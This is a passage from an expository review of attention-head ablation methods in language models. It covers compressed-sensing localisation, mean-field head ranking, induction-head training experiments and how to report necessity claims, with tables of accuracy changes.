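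The average preference for the right label can also move in the opposite direction from accuracy. For the divisibility rules in Pythia 410M, removing both groups of heads lowered this average by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 points. This can happen if, for example, the preference on one prompt rises from −0.1 to +0.1, making the answer correct, while the preference on another falls from 3.0 to 2.5 and the answer stays correct.

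The gains in accuracy are hard to interpret because the models barely do the task. If all the rules and pairs of numbers are equally common, always giving the more common label would score about 61% for the comparison rules and 71% for the divisibility rules. No intact model does better. After Wang set the writers' outputs to zero in Pythia 1B, accuracy on the divisibility rules fell to 31%, close to the 29% expected from always giving the rarer label. Replacing the same outputs with their averages raised accuracy to 63%. Some of these changes may therefore reflect a shift towards one label, rather than better or worse use of the rule. Wang's method of assigning roles guards against heads that simply favour one label, but the test that removes a whole group lacks this safeguard. Wang also includes no control that removes random heads.

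### The same heads on other tasks

Wang's groups kept their roles when the comparison and divisibility rules were swapped, but not on every task. In Pythia 410M, removing the six cancellers found with the comparison rules lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56 on antonyms, so these heads support the right answer there. On capitals, removing either group of cancellers raised the right answer's logit, by 0.14 for one group and 0.23 for the other. "Canceller" therefore describes what a head does in a particular task, and removing cancellers to improve one ability may damage another.

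Ranking heads by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, can also mislead. For each setting, Wang listed the 20 heads with the largest effects in either direction. Across the three models, the lists for the comparison rules included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. The lists for the divisibility rules included 16 of the 27 writers and only 1 of the 13 cancellers.

### Removing many combinations of heads

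Testing every combination of heads is impossible in a model with 1,024 of them. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, instead test 100 to 400 random combinations, each usually containing 1% to 5% of the heads. They then estimate each head's effect from the model's accuracy in these runs:

$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \epsilon$$

Here $y$ lists the accuracies, $\beta_0$ is the baseline, and $\Phi$ records which heads were missing from each run. The unknown $x$ gives the effect of removing each head, and $\epsilon$ is everything the sum leaves out. There are more unknowns than runs, so the method, called compressed sensing, assumes that only a few heads matter and uses a regression that sets most entries of $x$ to zero.

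Bair and colleagues then set the outputs of the five most important heads to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, these are 0.5% of all heads. The table compares the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the change from removing five random heads.

| Test in Llama 3.1 8B | Five selected heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | −40.6 | −6.0 |
| Arithmetic, with heads selected on school maths | −60.2 | +0.9 |
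| Short programming tasks | −11.7 | −1.2 |
| Other programming tasks, with the same heads | −15.9 | −2.7 |

Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by only about 1 point. Mean ablation, which replaces each head's output with its average, lowered accuracy on the school maths problems by 36.3 points. This is similar to the loss from zero ablation, so the unnatural zero output is not the main cause. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing five of 784 heads lowered accuracy on these problems by 60.5 points. These large losses are more convincing because they occurred despite any self-repair, in which the rest of the model compensates for the removed heads.

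The method is much less reliable for finding heads that can replace each other. If each run removes 2% of the heads, two particular heads are missing together in about one in 2,500 runs. In the parallel example above, 100 runs would almost certainly not remove both heads together, so the regression would give each an effect of zero. Bair and colleagues acknowledge that they treat interactions as noise.

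They also report that they could not localise the ability to answer questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing five heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by only 0.5 points on the biology questions and by about 3 on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions. The knowledge might be spread over many heads or stored mostly in MLP blocks, or the important heads might have backups.

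A large loss can also occur because the removed head does something more general than the ability under test. Removing a single head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on maths by 81 points, on programming by 63 and on the general benchmarks by 38. The model began repeating itself, so the head is necessary for almost everything, not maths in particular. In Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, removing one head lowered scores on both the hazardous-knowledge questions and a general knowledge test to near chance, but left scores on other language tests largely intact. Both affected tests are multiple-choice, and Bair and colleagues suggest that the head handles this format. A researcher who used only the hazardous-knowledge questions could easily have concluded that the head stores hazardous knowledge.

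Even the selected maths heads are not sufficient, since the models performed poorly when Bair and colleagues kept those heads and removed most of the others. Bair and colleagues also did not test prompts with a latent concept, so removing five heads may not be enough to make a model fail the geography puzzles.

### Heads whose output departs from their average

Another way to find important heads is to look for those that behave unusually during a task. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, estimate what each head would write at a given token from its average behavior over a large body of text. This estimate is called the mean field. For prompts that end in a colon, they measure how far a head departs from it:

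$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task prompts}}\left[z\right] - \hat{z}$$

where $z$ is the head's actual output at the colon and $\hat{z}$ is the mean-field estimate. They rank heads by the length of $r$, which requires one run per prompt and no patching.

Adler and colleagues compared the top ten heads with the ten selected by Todd and colleagues' causal indirect effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the two sets shared only two or three heads. To compare what the sets carry, the researchers built a function vector from each and added it to a prompt with no examples.

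| Task in Gemma 2 2B | Accuracy with heads chosen by causal effect | Accuracy with heads chosen by mean field |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 57% | 79% |
| Past tense | 47% | 96% |
| Country to capital | 91% | 1% |
| English to French | 0% | 38% |

For antonyms and the past tense, two largely different sets of heads can each induce the task. Neither set is therefore the only source of the signal, but the model may still need both. The heads chosen by causal effect are in layers 12 to 15, while those chosen by mean field are mostly in layers 6 to 9. If the later heads depend on the earlier ones, removing either set should impair performance. If the two sets work in parallel, the model may lose the ability only when both are removed. These transfer tests cannot distinguish the two cases because they add outputs instead of removing them.

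The mean-field method can also miss necessary heads. In GPT-2 small, it ranks several previous-token heads near the bottom because they do much the same thing in any text. Removing them could still break in-context copying, since induction heads depend on them. In GPT-J, the mean-field method selected four to seven of the ten heads that the causal method selected, and accuracy was about the same for both.

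### Training models to copy more or less

Researchers can also test necessity during training, by encouraging a model to form a particular kind of head and then checking whether the model relies on it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, with or without short sequences of random tokens that the model could continue by copying. One version of the training repeated the sequences in the same order, another repeated them in reverse, and a third mixed the two. The added sequences often produced earlier or stronger induction heads, but they did not consistently make the models better at learning from examples.

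Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer. With 24 heads per layer in the largest model, 2% is less than one head, so they presumably removed one per layer, or 30 of 720 (4%). The table shows the relative change in accuracy on simple tasks with ten examples, followed by the change after removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Training text | 0.5B: induction heads | 0.5B: random heads | 1B: induction heads | 1B: random heads |
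|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | −14.6% | −4.2% | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With repeats | −10.3% | +3.8% | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With reversed repeats | −8.3% | −1.2% | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both | −12.5% | 0.0% | −8.7% | −4.0% |

Removing induction heads reduced accuracy most in the models trained only on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz conclude that these models rely on a more concentrated set of heads, while extra training on copying leads to more distributed and redundant ones. But the random-head control weakens this conclusion. In the 0.5-billion-parameter models, the difference between removing induction heads and removing random heads is 10.4 points for the model trained on ordinary text and 14.1 for the one trained on text with repeats, which reverses the order. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the model trained on ordinary text still has the largest difference, at 15.5 points, but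 the model trained with reversed repeats is close behind at 13.6. The control is also noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest model trained on ordinary text improved its accuracy by 17%.

By contrast, Şahin and colleagues discouraged copying. Their model could still learn new tasks from examples, although only 1 of its 128 heads ever had a strong induction-style attention pattern, compared with 12 in an ordinary model. The pattern that remained was also a poor guide to what the heads did. Six of the ten heads that showed it most strongly lowered the logit of the token that an induction head would copy, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

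Some of this attention pattern may not come from learning to copy. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer from a partly trained model, which marks each position with its preceding token, and inserted it into an untrained model. The highest induction score among the untrained model's heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This is still low, but it suggests that some heads tend towards the pattern before any training. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations also showed that removing heads with high induction scores can have little effect on tasks where copying doesn't help.

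### What a necessity claim should report

The country-carrying heads in Gemma 2 27B would be good candidates for a proper test of necessity, because patching has already shown that they can change the answer. Researchers should mean-ablate them over prompts about many countries to remove the country information.

They should remove the layer 24 pair, the layer 35 pair and then both pairs together, to show whether the pairs act in parallel or as a chain. If accuracy stays high, they could use Gong and colleagues' method to look for heads that become more important after the removal, and remove those too. Holding every later component at its output from the intact model would not work, because those outputs already contain information from the layer 24 heads, and perhaps the finished answer, so the model could still produce Ottawa.

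For each pair, the report should give the size and direction of the effect on the right answer, and the change in accuracy. It should also compare the loss with that from removing many random pairs in nearby layers. Hu and colleagues' 20 random trios are a useful precedent because they show the effect of removing a typical trio as well as the average effect.

The test also needs other tasks, including one that states the country and asks for its capital, as in "France, Paris. Canada,". If the model needs the heads only to get from a city to its country, removing them should affect the Oshawa prompt much more than this one. Similar losses on both would suggest that the heads carry information about countries in general or help to produce capitals, and a loss on antonyms as well would point to broader damage. If the Oshawa prompt still works after researchers remove both pairs and any backups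 they can find, the country probably reaches the answer through many heads or through MLP blocks. Even removing a whole subspace from Llama 3.1 70B caused only a partial loss, so removing the heads may not cause a complete failure.
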